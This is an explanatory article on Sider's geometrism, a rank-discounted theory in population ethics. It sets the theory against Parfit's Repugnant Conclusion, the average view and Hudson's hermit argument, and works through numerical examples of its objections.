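# Sider's Geometrism: Diminishing Marginal Value as a Candidate for Parfit's Theory X

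## Parfit's Theory X and the views between total and average

Geometrism is a theory in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people ever live and who they are. The American philosopher Theodore Sider described it in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* (1991), a short article in the journal *Analysis*. The theory ranks the people in a possible world by how well their lives go and counts each further life for less by a constant factor. Sider did not think it was true, but offered it as a counterexample to James Hudson's 1987 claim that no theory of this kind could succeed.

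Geometrism is an axiology, a theory of which possible worlds are better than others. A world here includes its whole history, so its population is everyone who ever lives in it. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that non-consequentialists can also need an axiology, since a moralist who forbids certain ways of promoting the good still needs an account of what the good is.

Sider assumes that each person in a world has a life utility, a single number for all the utility she ever experiences. He leaves open whether utility is happiness, satisfied preferences or something else. A life with positive utility is worth living, one with negative utility is not, and one with zero utility is neither worth living nor worth ending.

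### The total view and the search for Theory X

The simplest axiology adds the numbers up. On the total view, the value of a world *w* is

TV(*w*) = the sum of U(*x*, *w*) over every person *x* who ever exists in *w*,

and the world with the greater sum is better. Suppose ten billion people each have a life utility of 100, for a total of one trillion. Now take lives at 0.01, with barely enough good in them to be worth having. Slightly more than a hundred trillion such lives have a greater total, so the total view ranks that huge, drab world above the splendid one. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, called this the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. Nobody will ever face such a choice, but Parfit did not think this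 rescued the total view. We can easily imagine a life barely worth living, and then we only have to imagine a great many of them.

Parfit had come to the subject through a different puzzle, which he called the Non-Identity Problem. If a community uses up its resources, it changes who marries whom and when they conceive their children, so after three centuries it may contain nobody who would have existed under a policy of conservation. Those later people are worse off than the people who would have lived in their place, yet the policy has been worse for none of them. When the same number of people would exist either way, Parfit could say that it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. He needed a more general theory for cases where the numbers differ, and he called whatever theory we ought to accept there Theory X.

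By the end of the book, Theory X had to meet four requirements. Three were to solve the Non-Identity Problem, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and avoid what Parfit called the Absurd Conclusion. The Absurd Conclusion arises for theories that cap the value of good lives in any one period but not the badness of bad ones. Suppose nearly everyone in a vast population flourishes, but one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. On such a theory, this population is very bad if everyone lives in the same century, but very good if the same people are spread over ten billion centuries.

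The remaining task was to solve the Mere Addition Paradox. In world A, everyone has a welfare level of 100. World A+ has those same people at 100 and an equally large group at 50, with no contact between the two groups. World B has as many people as A+, all at 80. A+ does not seem worse than A, since it only adds people who are glad to be alive. B seems better than A+, because the worse-off half gains 30 each while the better-off half loses 20 each. But many people also think B is worse than A, and these three judgements contradict one another.

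Parfit admitted that he had failed to find a theory that met all four requirements, though he thought others might succeed. Beard and Kaczmarek report in *On Theory X and What Matters Most* that he was still working on it when he died in 2017, and that by then several philosophers had tried to prove that no such theory can exist. Sider uses the name "Theory X" more loosely, for the true theory of which worlds are better, and tests his candidates mainly on the Repugnant Conclusion and on the addition of happy people.

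### Why the average view fails

On the average view, a world's value is its total welfare divided by the number of people who ever live. A world where every life has welfare 0.01 therefore has a value of 0.01 however many people it contains. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it also means that the number of people has no value in itself.

Sider objects to the average view with a case he adapts from Parfit. Adam and Eve are alone in the world, each with a life utility of 100, and they can create a hundred people who would each have 99. Their own lives will go equally well either way. If they have the children, total utility rises from 200 to 10,100, but the average drops from 100 to about 99.02. On the average view they would make the world worse, and an act utilitarian who holds that view must conclude that they would act wrongly. Sider finds this plainly false, and it is hard to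 disagree, because the children would have lives almost as good as Adam and Eve's and would make nobody worse off.

Parfit thought one could say without absurdity that something would be lost if a billion billion people lived *instead of* Eve and Adam, at a very slightly lower level, since nobody would have a life quite as good as theirs. But he found it absurd to claim, as the average view implies, that it would be worse if those people lived *in addition to* Eve and Adam. The average view also goes wrong when lives are bad. In a case Parfit called Hell Three, sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing, and promise that any new children will suffer slightly less. On the average view, it would be better to have the children, because their lives, though terrible, would raise the average.

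Average utilitarianism does not always imply, as critics often say, that we must kill people who are less happy than most. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, showed that this depends on what one averages. If we average the happiness of the people alive at each moment, a man enjoying 900 units a year among neighbours who enjoy 1,000 lowers the average, and his death would raise it. If we average over whole lives, as Parfit and Sider do, killing him lowers the average, because his life still counts and is now shorter and worse. But averaging over whole lives can imply that humanity ought to die out. Suppose human lives so far have contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, and a change of climate means that all future lives will contain 90,000. Every new life would lower the average, even though the best lives in our own world contain only 1,000 units.

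### Hurka's diminishing marginal value

The total view goes wrong when populations are enormous and the average view when they are tiny, so a natural alternative is a theory that behaves like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposed such a theory, based on the idea that extra people have more value when there are few people than when there are many. According to Sider, Hurka drew on our attitude to endangered species. We go to great lengths to protect the last few members of a species simply because so few are left, and perhaps something similar holds for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* illustrates such a view with Noah, who would have had a much stronger obligation to have children after the Flood than we have now.

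Hurka presented the theory as a graph. Population size runs along the horizontal axis and value up the vertical one, and there is a separate curve for each level of average utility. To evaluate a world, one works out its average, finds the curve for that average and reads off its height at the world's population. Greaves writes the idea as a formula,

value = average utility × *g*(*n*),

where *n* is the number of people and *g* is a function that always rises, but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling.

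Suppose, as an illustration that is not Hurka's own, that *g*(*n*) = *n*/(*n* + 10), which rises towards 1 as *n* grows. The value of a world is then its total utility divided by *n* + 10.

| World | Total | Average | Value with *g*(*n*) = *n*/(*n* + 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam and Eve alone, at 100 | 200 | 100 | 16.67 |
| Adam and Eve with a hundred children at 99 | 10,100 | 99.02 | 90.18 |
| Adam and Eve with one child at 50 | 250 | 83.33 | 19.23 |
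| A thousand people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 99.01 |
| The same thousand, and one more person at 50 | 100,050 | 99.95 | 98.96 |
| A hundred trillion people at 0.01 | one trillion | 0.01 | just under 0.01 |

This view allows Adam and Eve to have their hundred children, and it keeps the value of the multitude at 0.01 below 0.01 however many people there are, so it avoids both of the earlier difficulties. The problem is that adding a person at 50 makes Adam and Eve's world better but makes a world of a thousand people at 100 worse. The extra person makes the population slightly larger, which is a gain, but also drops the world onto a lower curve, and in a large population the drop outweighs the gain.

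Sider reports that Hurka accepted this consequence, admitting that merely adding a person whose life is worth living but below the average can sometimes make the world worse. According to Chappell's blog post *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) and the discussion beneath it, Hurka defended his view by appealing to other kinds of value, such as aesthetic value, where adding something good need not improve the whole. Chappell, who also gives some weight to average welfare, calls the consequence a bullet to bite but considers the alternatives worse.

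### What counts as a compromise theory

Hurka's graph is one way of striking the balance among many, since many mathematical functions have roughly the right shape. Sider therefore defines the whole class. A compromise theory, in his sense, must meet two conditions:

- It avoids the Repugnant Conclusion by letting the value that additional happy people contribute, at a given level of utility, approach zero as the population grows.
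- At low populations the values of worlds approximate their total values, and at high populations they approximate their average values.

The avoidance of the Repugnant Conclusion has to be part of the definition, because it is not enough for the value of an extra life to approach zero. Parfit, who considered a view of this kind, gave the reason. If successive lives are worth 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, each adds less than the one before, yet their sum grows past any limit, and enough of them could outweigh anything. If they are worth 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the sum never reaches 2. Halving is only one example of a decline that works, but the values do have to shrink fast enough to keep their sum below some limit. (Parfit rejected the view anyway, because he could not believe in a similar ceiling on the badness of suffering.)

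### Hudson and the hermit

Hudson thought Hurka should not have accepted the result about below-average lives. Sider states the argument in terms of what he calls mere addition. In a mere addition, someone creates exactly one person, whose life utility is positive. Neither the act nor the new person's existence affects anyone else's utility, and the agent's only alternative was to do nothing.

Sider uses "mere addition" slightly differently from Parfit. For Parfit, it is a relation between two outcomes, one of which contains extra people, perhaps a great many, who have lives worth living and affect nobody else, and whose existence involves no social injustice. For Sider, it is an act, and he has to specify the alternatives because he is asking whether the act is right. An act utilitarian judges an act against everything else the agent could have done, so creating a happy person might improve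 the world and still be wrong if the agent could have cured a disease instead. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the act is right unless it makes the world worse.

Here is Hudson's argument as it applies to the average view, in Sider's version:

1. I perform an act of mere addition and create a hermit, who has a life worth living and never interacts with anyone.
2. If the average view is correct, my act is wrong when the hermit's life falls below the average of all the other lives in history, and right when it lies above.
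3. The ancient Egyptians count towards that average. If there were very many of them and they lived much better than the hermit, he lowers it. If they were many and wretched, he raises it.
4. So, on the average view, whether I act rightly depends on how the ancient Egyptians fared.
5. It cannot depend on that.
6. Therefore the average view is false.

The first four lines are arithmetic, so the argument depends on the fifth. Parfit had made the same point bluntly when he wrote that "research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to our decision whether to have children." Someone who agrees with Hurka that the value of a part depends on the whole it joins could deny this. But denying it is uncomfortable here, since the Egyptians are long dead and they and the hermit have no effect on each other.

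The argument also applies to Hurka's theory, with one extra step. Because the theory allows mere addition to make some world worse, we can take such a world and imagine another just like it except that it also contains ancient peoples with very low utilities. In this second world, the same addition does not make things worse. In the illustration above, a hermit at 50 lowers the value of a world of a thousand people at 100. If that world's past also included a thousand Egyptians at −90, the same hermit would raise its value from 4.98 to 5.00. Whether creating him is right or wrong therefore depends on whether those Egyptians existed.

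Sider calls Hudson's case against Hurka convincing but of little interest in itself, because Hurka's theory is only one compromise among many. Hudson made a much broader claim in the passage that Sider quotes, where he imagines a theory that resembles the total view when the population is small and the average view when it is large, and says that it "falls prey to all the objections" to the average view. Hudson adds that a theory that escapes the Repugnant Conclusion would be attractive, but not if it also faced those objections.

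The hermit case refutes Hurka's theory because, on that theory, adding a good life can make a world worse. Hudson needs this to be true of every compromise theory, and he infers it from their resemblance to the average view at large populations. Sider attacks this inference. Two theories can assign nearly the same values to large worlds and still disagree about whether adding one more happy person is a tiny gain or a tiny loss. Greaves argues similarly that the inference would hold if a compromise theory had to match the average view in every respect, but it doesn't.

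The original hermit argument concerns only whether the Egyptians can change the hermit's contribution from positive to negative. It allows them to affect the size of that contribution, as they do on any theory that gives extra people diminishing value. Sider concedes that a variant with two hermits makes trouble for geometrism because of this effect on size. To refute Hudson's general claim, Sider needed only one theory that meets both conditions for a compromise and on which a life worth living always adds some value, however small.

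## How geometrism values a population

Sider sorts the people in a world into two lists. The good list contains everyone with a positive or zero life utility, starting with the best life. The bad list contains everyone with a negative life utility, starting with the worst. (When people tie, their order makes no difference.) He then chooses a discount constant *r*, which can be any number greater than one. The life at the top of each list counts in full, the next counts for its utility divided by *r*, the one after that for its utility divided by *r*², and so on. If *u*₁, *u*₂, *u*₃ … are the utilities on the good list and *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ … those on the bad list, the geometric value of a world *w* is

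GV(*w*) = (*u*₁ + *u*₂/*r* + *u*₃/*r*² + …) + (*v*₁ + *v*₂/*r* + *v*₃/*r*² + …).

The divisor for the *i*-th life on either list is *r* to the power *i* − 1. One world is better than another if and only if its geometric value is greater. Different choices of *r* rank worlds differently, so geometrism is a family of theories. Some later papers, such as *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga 2021), instead multiply by powers of a number β between zero and one, which is equivalent if β is 1/*r*.

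*Rank-additive population axiology* (Pivato 2018) offers a picture that makes the two lists look less arbitrary. In it, everyone who could ever exist stands in a line from the best life to the worst, with a zero for each person who never exists. An infinite row of zeros separates the good lives from the bad ones, and Sider's formula counts inwards from both ends. A life at exactly zero joins the row in the middle. It contributes nothing and pushes nobody down either list, so it makes the world neither better nor worse.

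### Rank, not order of birth

Geometrism discounts a life according to how well it goes compared with the others, whenever the person lives, although the phrase "diminishing marginal value" can suggest that each new person counts for less than the one before. A new person can enter at the top of the good list and move everyone else on it down a place. Here are three worlds with *r* = 2, which is much too large to be plausible but keeps the arithmetic simple.

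| Life utilities | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | 10 + 6/2 | 13 |
| 10, 8 and 6 | 10 + 8/2 + 6/4 | 15.5 |
| 12, 10 and 6 | 12 + 10/2 + 6/4 | 18.5 |

If we add a life at 8 to the original pair, it ranks second and counts for 4. The life at 6 drops to third and counts for 1.5 instead of 3, so the total value rises by 2.5. If we instead add a life at 12, it counts in full but halves the weight of both other lives, and the total rises by 5.5. Nobody's life goes worse in either case, since a lower rank changes only how much a life counts in the sum.

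Discounting by date of birth would give a much less attractive theory. Suppose a person with a life at 2 is born before a person with a life at 10. With *r* = 2, their world would be worth 2 + 5 = 7. If another person with a life at 2 were born between them, the world would be worth 2 + 1 + 2.5 = 5.5, so adding a good life would make the world worse.

### Why a good life always adds value

Sider proves that, under geometrism, a mere addition always makes a world better. The newcomer joins the good list, and the bad list stays the same. The ranks above hers don't change. At her own rank, she is better off than the previous occupant, unless she comes last and fills a new rank. Everyone below her moves down one place, so each lower rank goes to someone at least as well off as its previous occupant, and the last person takes a new rank at the end. Since no rank gets a worse life and the newcomer's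 gets a better one or a new one, the sum must rise. The same argument in reverse shows that adding a life below zero always makes a world worse.

The proof relies only on the ordering by welfare and on the weights being positive. It holds whether the weights fall quickly, slowly or not at all.

How much a newcomer adds depends on who else is on the good list. If *n* people are already on it, a new life at *u* adds at least *u*/*rⁿ*, and exactly that much when all of them are better off. On the illustrative version of Hurka's theory above, the hermit at 50 who joins a thousand people at 100 makes the world worse, unless its past also contained a thousand wretched Egyptians. Under geometrism with *r* = 1.01, he adds about 0.0024. The wretched Egyptians don't affect this figure because they are on the other list. A thousand happy Egyptians at 100 would reduce it to about a ten-millionth, but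 no number of them could make it negative.

### Why the Repugnant Conclusion fails

Now take a world of *n* people who all have the same positive life utility *k*. Its value is

*k* × (1 + 1/*r* + 1/*r*² + … + 1/*rⁿ*⁻¹).

This is the start of a geometric series, whose infinite sum is *k*/(1 − 1/*r*). Any finite number of people therefore have a total value below that limit. (The appendix to the version of the article on Sider's website prints the limit without the division sign, but his main text has it right.)

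With *r* = 1.01, the limit is 101 times *k*, so any number of lives at 1 is worth less than 101 in total. Two lives at 100 are worth 100 + 99.01, or about 199, so they are better than any population at 1. The limit on drab lives helps only because enough better lives can always exceed it, since the limit rises in proportion to the level of the lives.

Under the theory, it is also better for Adam and Eve to have their children. With *r* = 1.01, adding a hundred children, each at a welfare level of 99, raises the value of their world from about 199 to about 6,377.

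Sider concludes that geometrism is a compromise between valuing total welfare and valuing average welfare. In small populations, if *r* is close to one, the divisors are also close to one, so a world's value is close to its total welfare. In large populations where everyone has the same welfare *k*, a world's value is close to *k*/(1 − 1/*r*), which is proportional to the average.

The restriction to equal populations matters more than Sider's brief discussion suggests, because geometrism can be nothing like the average view for unequal populations. With *r* = 1.01, a thousand people at 100 are worth about 10,099.5. If we add a million people at 1, the average falls to about 1.1, but the value hardly changes and is still almost as high as if all 1,001,000 people were at 100.

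Bossert and colleagues define a "limit property", on which the welfare of any fixed group matters less and less as more equally well-off people are added to the population. They prove that no theory in a broad class of variable value theories, which includes geometrism, can have this property, avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and accept every mere addition. Geometrism avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and accepts every mere addition, so it must lack the limit property. Someone defending Hudson could reply that a theory without this property does not really resemble the average view at large populations, and so was never among his targets.

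### What the ceiling commits one to

Because the total value of lives at any given level has a limit, enough very good lives can outweigh any number of drab lives, but also any number of lives that are almost as good. With *r* = 1.01, any number of lives at 99 are together worth less than 9,999, while 463 lives at 100 are worth about 9,999.18. So 463 people at 100 are better than any number of people at 99.

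Geometrism therefore violates what the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Quantity Condition. Take any two positive welfare levels, one slightly lower than the other, and any number of people at the higher level. The condition says that some larger number of people at the lower level would be at least as good. This sounds modest, but Arrhenius has a short proof that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion:

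1. Start with any population at 100. By the Quantity Condition, some larger population at 99 is at least as good, some still larger population at 98 is at least as good as that, and so on.
2. After 99 steps we reach an enormous population at 1. It is at least as good as the population we started with, because "at least as good as" is transitive.
3. Now imagine the same number of people at 2. Everyone in this population is equally well off, and better off than everyone in the population at 1, so it is better.
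4. It is therefore also better than the original population at 100. If lives at 2 are barely worth living, this is the Repugnant Conclusion.

The third step contains the only further moral condition, which is hard to deny. But the proof also assumes that a finite number of slight reductions leads from a very good life to a drab one. Thomas (2018), in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology*, calls this assumption "Small Steps" and argues that we could reject it. In his main example, a pair of numbers represents each level of welfare, and any difference in the first number outweighs every difference in the second. However many times we lower the second number, we never reach a life with a lower first number. A geometrist cannot reject Small Steps, because Sider gives each life a single number and 99 steps of one unit lead from 100 to 1, so she has to reject the Quantity Condition instead.

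Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, gives her a reason to do so. He criticises an argument Parfit published in 2016, which starts from a weaker premise called Substitution. It says that for any population of good lives, there is a better population at some lower level. Parfit thought that repeating this step would eventually lead down to lives barely worth living. Broome replies that the reductions might keep shrinking, so that the levels never fall below a limit well above that point. The Quantity Condition rules this out by requiring a single size of reduction that extra people can compensate for in every population. The two principles differ only in the order of "for any population" and "there is a reduction", and Broome doubts that we can reliably detect such a subtle difference by intuition.

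Broome does not discuss geometrism, but it fits his description exactly. With *r* = 1.01, 533 lives at 99.5 are better than 463 lives at 100, although no number of lives at 99 is. From 99.5 we can step down again to a larger and better population, but the step must be smaller. We could go on like this forever without reaching 99.

This is a good reply to the claim that anyone who accepts Substitution must accept the Repugnant Conclusion. But the particular case is still odd. Someone who thinks that a billion people at 99 is better than 463 at 100 is comparing just two worlds, and she need not be confused about the order of quantifiers. Broome also points out that many people reject even Substitution, because they think that adding people is neither good nor bad. A geometrist can't appeal to that view, because she thinks every additional good life makes the world better.

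Other theories share some of this drawback. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) call one type of good "weakly superior" to another if enough of it is better than any amount of the other. They prove that if very good lives are weakly superior to drab ones, and a series of slight worsenings leads from one to the other, then some type of life in the series is weakly superior to one that is only marginally worse. Their theorem requires just one such pair, but on geometrism every pair of positive levels is like this, however close the levels are.

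They also argue that superiority does not require one good to be infinitely better than another, and geometrism illustrates this. A single life at 100 is worth only slightly more than a single life at 99, and two lives at 99 are better than one at 100. The superiority appears only in larger numbers, when there are enough people at 100 that their combined value is close to its limit.

### The choice of *r*

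Sider says only that the most plausible versions of the theory have an *r* close to one. The table below shows how much the results depend on how close *r* is to one.

| *r* | Limit for lives at 1 | Lives at 100 needed to beat any number at 1 | Lives at 100 needed to beat any number at 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 1.01 | 101 | 2 | 463 |
| 1 + 10⁻⁶ | about 1 million | 10,051 | about 4.6 million |
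| 1 + 10⁻¹³ | about 10 trillion | about 101 billion | about 46 trillion |

With *r* = 2, a single life at 100 is better than any number of lives at 50, which is absurd. Bringing *r* closer to one avoids such results in small populations, but it also makes it easier for many drab lives to outweigh fewer good ones. With *r* = 1 + 10⁻¹³, ten billion people at 100 are worse than about 1.05 trillion people at 1. On the total view, just over a trillion would be enough, so at this scale the two theories are almost indistinguishable. Geometrism still avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because about 101 billion people at 100 are better than any number at 1. But Parfit stated that conclusion for populations of ten billion or more, and with this *r*, ten billion people at 100 are worse than a large enough population at 1.

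Whether this result is repugnant depends on how good a life at 1 is. If only lives at 0.01 or below are barely worth living, the ten billion are better than any number of such lives, since the total value of lives at 0.01 has a limit of about a tenth of the ten billion's value. If lives at 1 are also barely worth living, we would need an *r* of at least about 1 + 10⁻¹² for the ten billion to be better than any number of them.

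Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, raise a similar worry about other variable value views. They argue that a theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion as a general claim and still imply countless instances of it, and that anyone who finds the general claim repugnant should find those instances just as bad. They set Sider's theory aside because their argument concerns views that reject some mere additions. But the distinction between the general claim and its instances also applies to geometrism, and a geometrist who chooses an *r* very close to one has to address it.

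The geometrist also cannot adjust *r* to solve one problem without affecting the other. For any *r* close to one, the number of lives at 100 needed to beat any number at 99 is about 458 times the number needed to beat any number at 1. If she lowers *r* to protect smaller populations of very good lives from drab ones, she also lowers the population size at which no number of extra people can make up for a loss of one unit each.

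### Why the weights are geometric

Sider does not explain why the weights should shrink by a constant factor. He did not need a constant factor to answer Hudson. Weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on also have a finite sum, and a theory that applied them to the same lists would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and accept every mere addition.

Pivato gives a reason. He considers theories that rank people by welfare, convert each person's utility into a contribution that may depend on her rank, and add up the contributions. Under his principle of "Top-independence in good worlds", if nobody in two worlds has a life below zero, adding the same person to both must not change which world is better, provided she is better off than everyone already in either.

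We can see what the principle requires by comparing a world with lives at 10 and 6 to a world with a single life at 12, and then adding a life at 20 to each.

| Weights | 10 and 6 | 12 alone | 20, 10 and 6 | 20 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4 … | 13 | 12 | 26.5 | 26 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9 … | 11.5 | 12 | 23.17 | 23 |

The newcomer moves everyone else down one place in both worlds. With geometric weights, this divides all the old contributions by the same number, so the gap between the worlds shrinks but their ranking cannot change. With weights of 1, 1/4 and 1/9, a life loses three-quarters of its weight when it drops from first place to second, but only five-ninths when it drops from second to third. The single life at 12 therefore loses proportionally more than the pair, and the ranking reverses.

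Pivato proves that, among the theories he considers, only those with geometric weights satisfy the principle. His result allows a theory to transform utilities before weighting them. It does not require the weights to shrink, since equal weights, which give the total view, also satisfy the principle. It also does not require bad lives to have the same discount as good ones. The principle covers only newcomers at the very top, and geometrism can reverse its ranking of two worlds when the same person joins both lower down.

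### What Sider claimed for the theory

Sider calls geometrism combined with act utilitarianism "Geometric Utilitarianism", or GU. On this view, mere addition is always right, which is all Sider needed against Hudson. Hudson had also directed versions of the hermit argument at more complicated forms of the average view, and Sider thought one could construct matching versions of geometrism that would escape those too.

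Sider writes, "I do not advocate GU, for it has other problems," and a footnote mentions its extreme results about distributive justice and the variant with two hermits. He concludes only that Hudson has not shown compromise theories to be a bad idea, and that one of them might still be Theory X.

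## Objections from inequality, unaffected people and suffering

Sider concedes two problems in a footnote, the extreme results about distributive justice and the variant with two hermits, but gives no numbers for either. He does not mention a third problem, that the formula limits the total badness of lives with negative welfare, however many there are.

### Inequality

When *r* = 2, geometrism can rank an unequal world above an equal one with a higher total. If two people each have a life utility of 10, the total is 20 and the value is 10 + 10/2 = 15. If one person has 18 and the other has 1, the total is only 19, but the value is 18 + 1/2 = 18.5. The total view and the average view both rank the equal world higher, so one can object to geometrism's ranking without caring about equality.

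Arrhenius's main objection to Sider is that Geometrism violates Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, a condition he takes from the economist Yew-Kwang Ng: a perfectly equal population is better than an unequal one of the same size with a lower total. He also shows that no choice of *r* avoids the violation. If two people start at the same positive level, and one gains *x* while the other loses a slightly larger amount *z*, the person who gains now ranks first and counts in full, while the other's loss counts for only *z*/*r*. The value therefore rises whenever *z* is less than *r* times *x*. Since *r* is greater than one, some *z* larger than *x* always meets that condition. With *r* = 1.01, raising one person by 1 and lowering the other by 1.005 counts as an improvement.

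A net loss of 0.005 is small, but the loss the theory allows grows with the number of people ranked between the winner and the loser. With *r* = 1.01, the weight of a life halves about every 70 places. In a population of a thousand people at 100, the result of lowering one person to zero and raising another to 100.01 would be better on this theory. The table shows two larger cases with the same *r*. The second follows the pattern of an example Arrhenius gives without numbers.

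| World | Total | Average | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand people at 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,009.95 |
| One person at 1,010 and 999 at zero | 1,010 | 1.01 | 1,010 |
| 1,001,000 people at 100 | 100,100,000 | 100 | 10,100 |
| One person at 101, 999 at 100 and a million at 1 | 1,100,001 | 1.10 | 10,100.52 |

In the second case, a million people lose 99 units of welfare each and one person gains 1, yet geometrism ranks the outcome as an improvement. In large unequal worlds, the theory's ranking depends almost entirely on the welfare of the best-off people.

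Pivato calls this problem "excess inegalitarianism" and gives an even starker example. Some people are well off, at 100, and a billion times as many are miserable, at 0.1. We can either raise the single best-off person from 100 to 100.0002 or raise all the miserable people from 0.1 to 1. Under Geometrism, helping the one person is better if there are enough well-off people. With *r* = 1.01, 1,400 well-off people are enough. Helping the 1.4 trillion miserable people then adds about 0.00008 to the total value, while helping the best-off person adds 0.0002.

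A geometrist can reply that these results come from a large *r*. With an *r* of about 1 + 10⁻¹², ten billion people at 100 are still better than any number at 1, but the best-off of the ten billion counts for only about one per cent more than the worst-off. For populations of roughly the present size, that bias is too small to matter much. But geometrism applies to all possible worlds, and with the same *r*, the best-off of ten trillion people counts for about 22,000 times as much as the worst-off. A smaller *r* only moves the extreme results to larger populations, and Pivato proves that related rank-based theories cannot both avoid the Repugnant Conclusion and wholly remove the problem.

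Among lives below zero, Geometrism is instead biased towards equality, because the worst life comes first in the list of bad lives and so gets the most weight. With *r* = 2, lives at −18 and −1 have a value of −18.5, while two lives at −10 have a value of −15. Geometrism therefore ranks the equal world higher, even though its total welfare is lower.

This creates an odd change at zero. If a thousand people are at 100 and one woman is at −1, with *r* = 1.01, raising her to zero increases the value of the world by 1, since hers is the only bad life. Raising her from zero to 1 then increases it by about 0.00005, because she now ranks below everyone else on the good list. Pivato thinks worries about this discontinuity are misconceived. In his line of possible people, a person who crosses zero jumps over the infinitely many who never exist, so we should not expect the same weights on both sides.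 That may explain why a theory could treat the two steps differently, but the woman gains the same amount from each.

### The two hermits

Hudson's case concerned whether to create a hermit at all. In Sider's variant, someone creates two hermits, and the welfare of the ancient Egyptians affects how much the hermits' lives count relative to each other. To see how this could change a decision, suppose *r* = 2 and one can create either two hermits with welfare levels of 9 and 6.5 or two with levels of 10 and 4.

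| Hermits | No Egyptians | Two Egyptians at 8 | Two Egyptians at 20 | Two Egyptians at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 6.5 | 12.25 | 15.81 | 33.06 | 13 |
| 10 and 4 | 12 | 16.5 | 33 | 12.75 |

Without any Egyptians, creating the hermits at 9 and 6.5 is better than creating them at 10 and 4. If two Egyptians lived at 8, they would rank between the hermits and push the lower one from second place to fourth. The gain from having that hermit at 6.5 instead of 4 would shrink from 1.25 to about 0.31, which is less than the loss of 1 from having the other at 9 instead of 10. Egyptians at 20 would reduce the weight of both hermits by the same factor, and Egyptians at 2 would rank below both hermits in either case, so neither group would change which outcome is better. Egyptians below zero would not change it either, because they are ranked on a separate list. In choices like this, where the same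 number of people with good lives will exist either way, unaffected people can matter only if their welfare lies between the highest and lowest levels at stake.

When two outcomes contain different numbers of people, people lower in the welfare ordering can also affect which outcome ranks higher. With *r* = 2, two hermits at 10 and 6 have a value of 13, and a single hermit at 12 has a value of 12. If one Egyptian at 5 is added to each world, the pair's world is worth 14.25 and the single hermit's world is worth 14.5. The ranking reverses because the extra hermit moves the Egyptian down a place.

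In one way, this is much less serious than the original objection, since creating either pair of hermits makes the world better, whatever happened in Egypt. But an act utilitarian must choose the best option available, so if the Egyptians at 8 existed, it would be wrong to create the hermits at 9 and 6.5. Research in Egyptology would then be relevant to deciding whom to create, which Parfit found absurd.

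In another way, geometrism does worse than the theories it was supposed to improve on. If two options contain the same number of people, the one with the higher total is better on the average view and Hurka's theory, and the unaffected people cancel out. They may not cancel out on geometrism, so the problem extends even to ordinary choices that create nobody. Suppose a doctor can raise the life utility of the better-off of two patients by 1 or that of the worse-off by 2, without changing anyone's rank. With *r* = 1.01, she should treat the worse-off patient if at most 68 people in the whole of history rank between the two, and the better-off patient if 69 or more do, but it is hard to see why that number should matter to her choice.

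Kalle Grill's more recent "sum of averages" view faces a similar objection. It takes the average welfare in each period of history and adds up the averages, so people who lived wholly in another period make no difference to whether we should create someone now. But *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* argues that this avoids only the most literal version of the objection, because the value of a new life still depends on other lives that seem irrelevant. One could object to geometrism in much the same way. Grill's view also has a defect that geometrism lacks, since it can rank one outcome above another in which the same people exist and are all better off.

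Pivato discusses the general principle that Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson call Existence Independence, which says that how we compare outcomes for one group should not depend on the welfare, or even the existence, of people outside it. Theories that weight lives by rank violate this principle in an especially basic way, since we cannot know the ranks of a group's members without knowing about everyone else. Pivato considers several ways to limit the problem.

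If we count only the people our decisions affect, separate groups can jointly choose a worse outcome. Suppose a colony on another planet has lost contact with Earth. With *r* = 2, the colonists choose lives at 9 and 6.5 over lives at 10 and 4, and the people on Earth choose lives at 8.1 and 8 over two lives at 8. Each group picks the better option for its own planet, but together their choices give a world with a value of 15.86, while the rejected options would have given 16.5. Both groups will discover this if the planets regain contact.

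Pivato's other restrictions have similar drawbacks. If we ignore the past, our ranking of two futures can change merely because somebody has died. If we count only people whose welfare we know or can predict, an archaeological discovery can change it. Counting only people who live after a fixed date avoids both results but makes ethics depend on an arbitrary choice of date. His remaining option is to treat unknown lives like any other uncertainty, by assigning probabilities to how many there are and how well they go and then maximising expected value. A geometrist can then decide without knowing the history of Egypt, although new evidence about the Egyptians would change the probabilities and could change what she ought to do.

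A very large unaffected population does not remove the problem for geometrism. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove that with such a population the average view and many other theories come to agree with theories that add up a separate value for each life. But their results for rank-based weights assume that the worst-off count most, so they do not cover geometrism. Sider's formula leads instead to an extreme preference for the better-off. If enough unaffected people rank between two affected people, the slightest benefit to the better-off one outweighs any benefit to the other that leaves her below the people in between.

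### The limit on the badness of suffering

Geometrism discounts bad lives in the same way as good ones, so their total badness also has a limit. With *r* = 1.01, any number of lives at −10 together count for less than 1,010 on the negative side. A single life at 1,100 would outweigh them all, and so would eleven lives at 100. A world with eleven very happy people at 100 and a trillion people at −10, whose lives are worse than nothing, would therefore count as good overall.

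Parfit thought such a ceiling much less plausible than the Repugnant Conclusion, and illustrated the point with two imaginary hells. In one, ten innocent people suffer agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million innocent people suffer the same agony for one day less. The second is plainly worse, although each person in it suffers slightly less.

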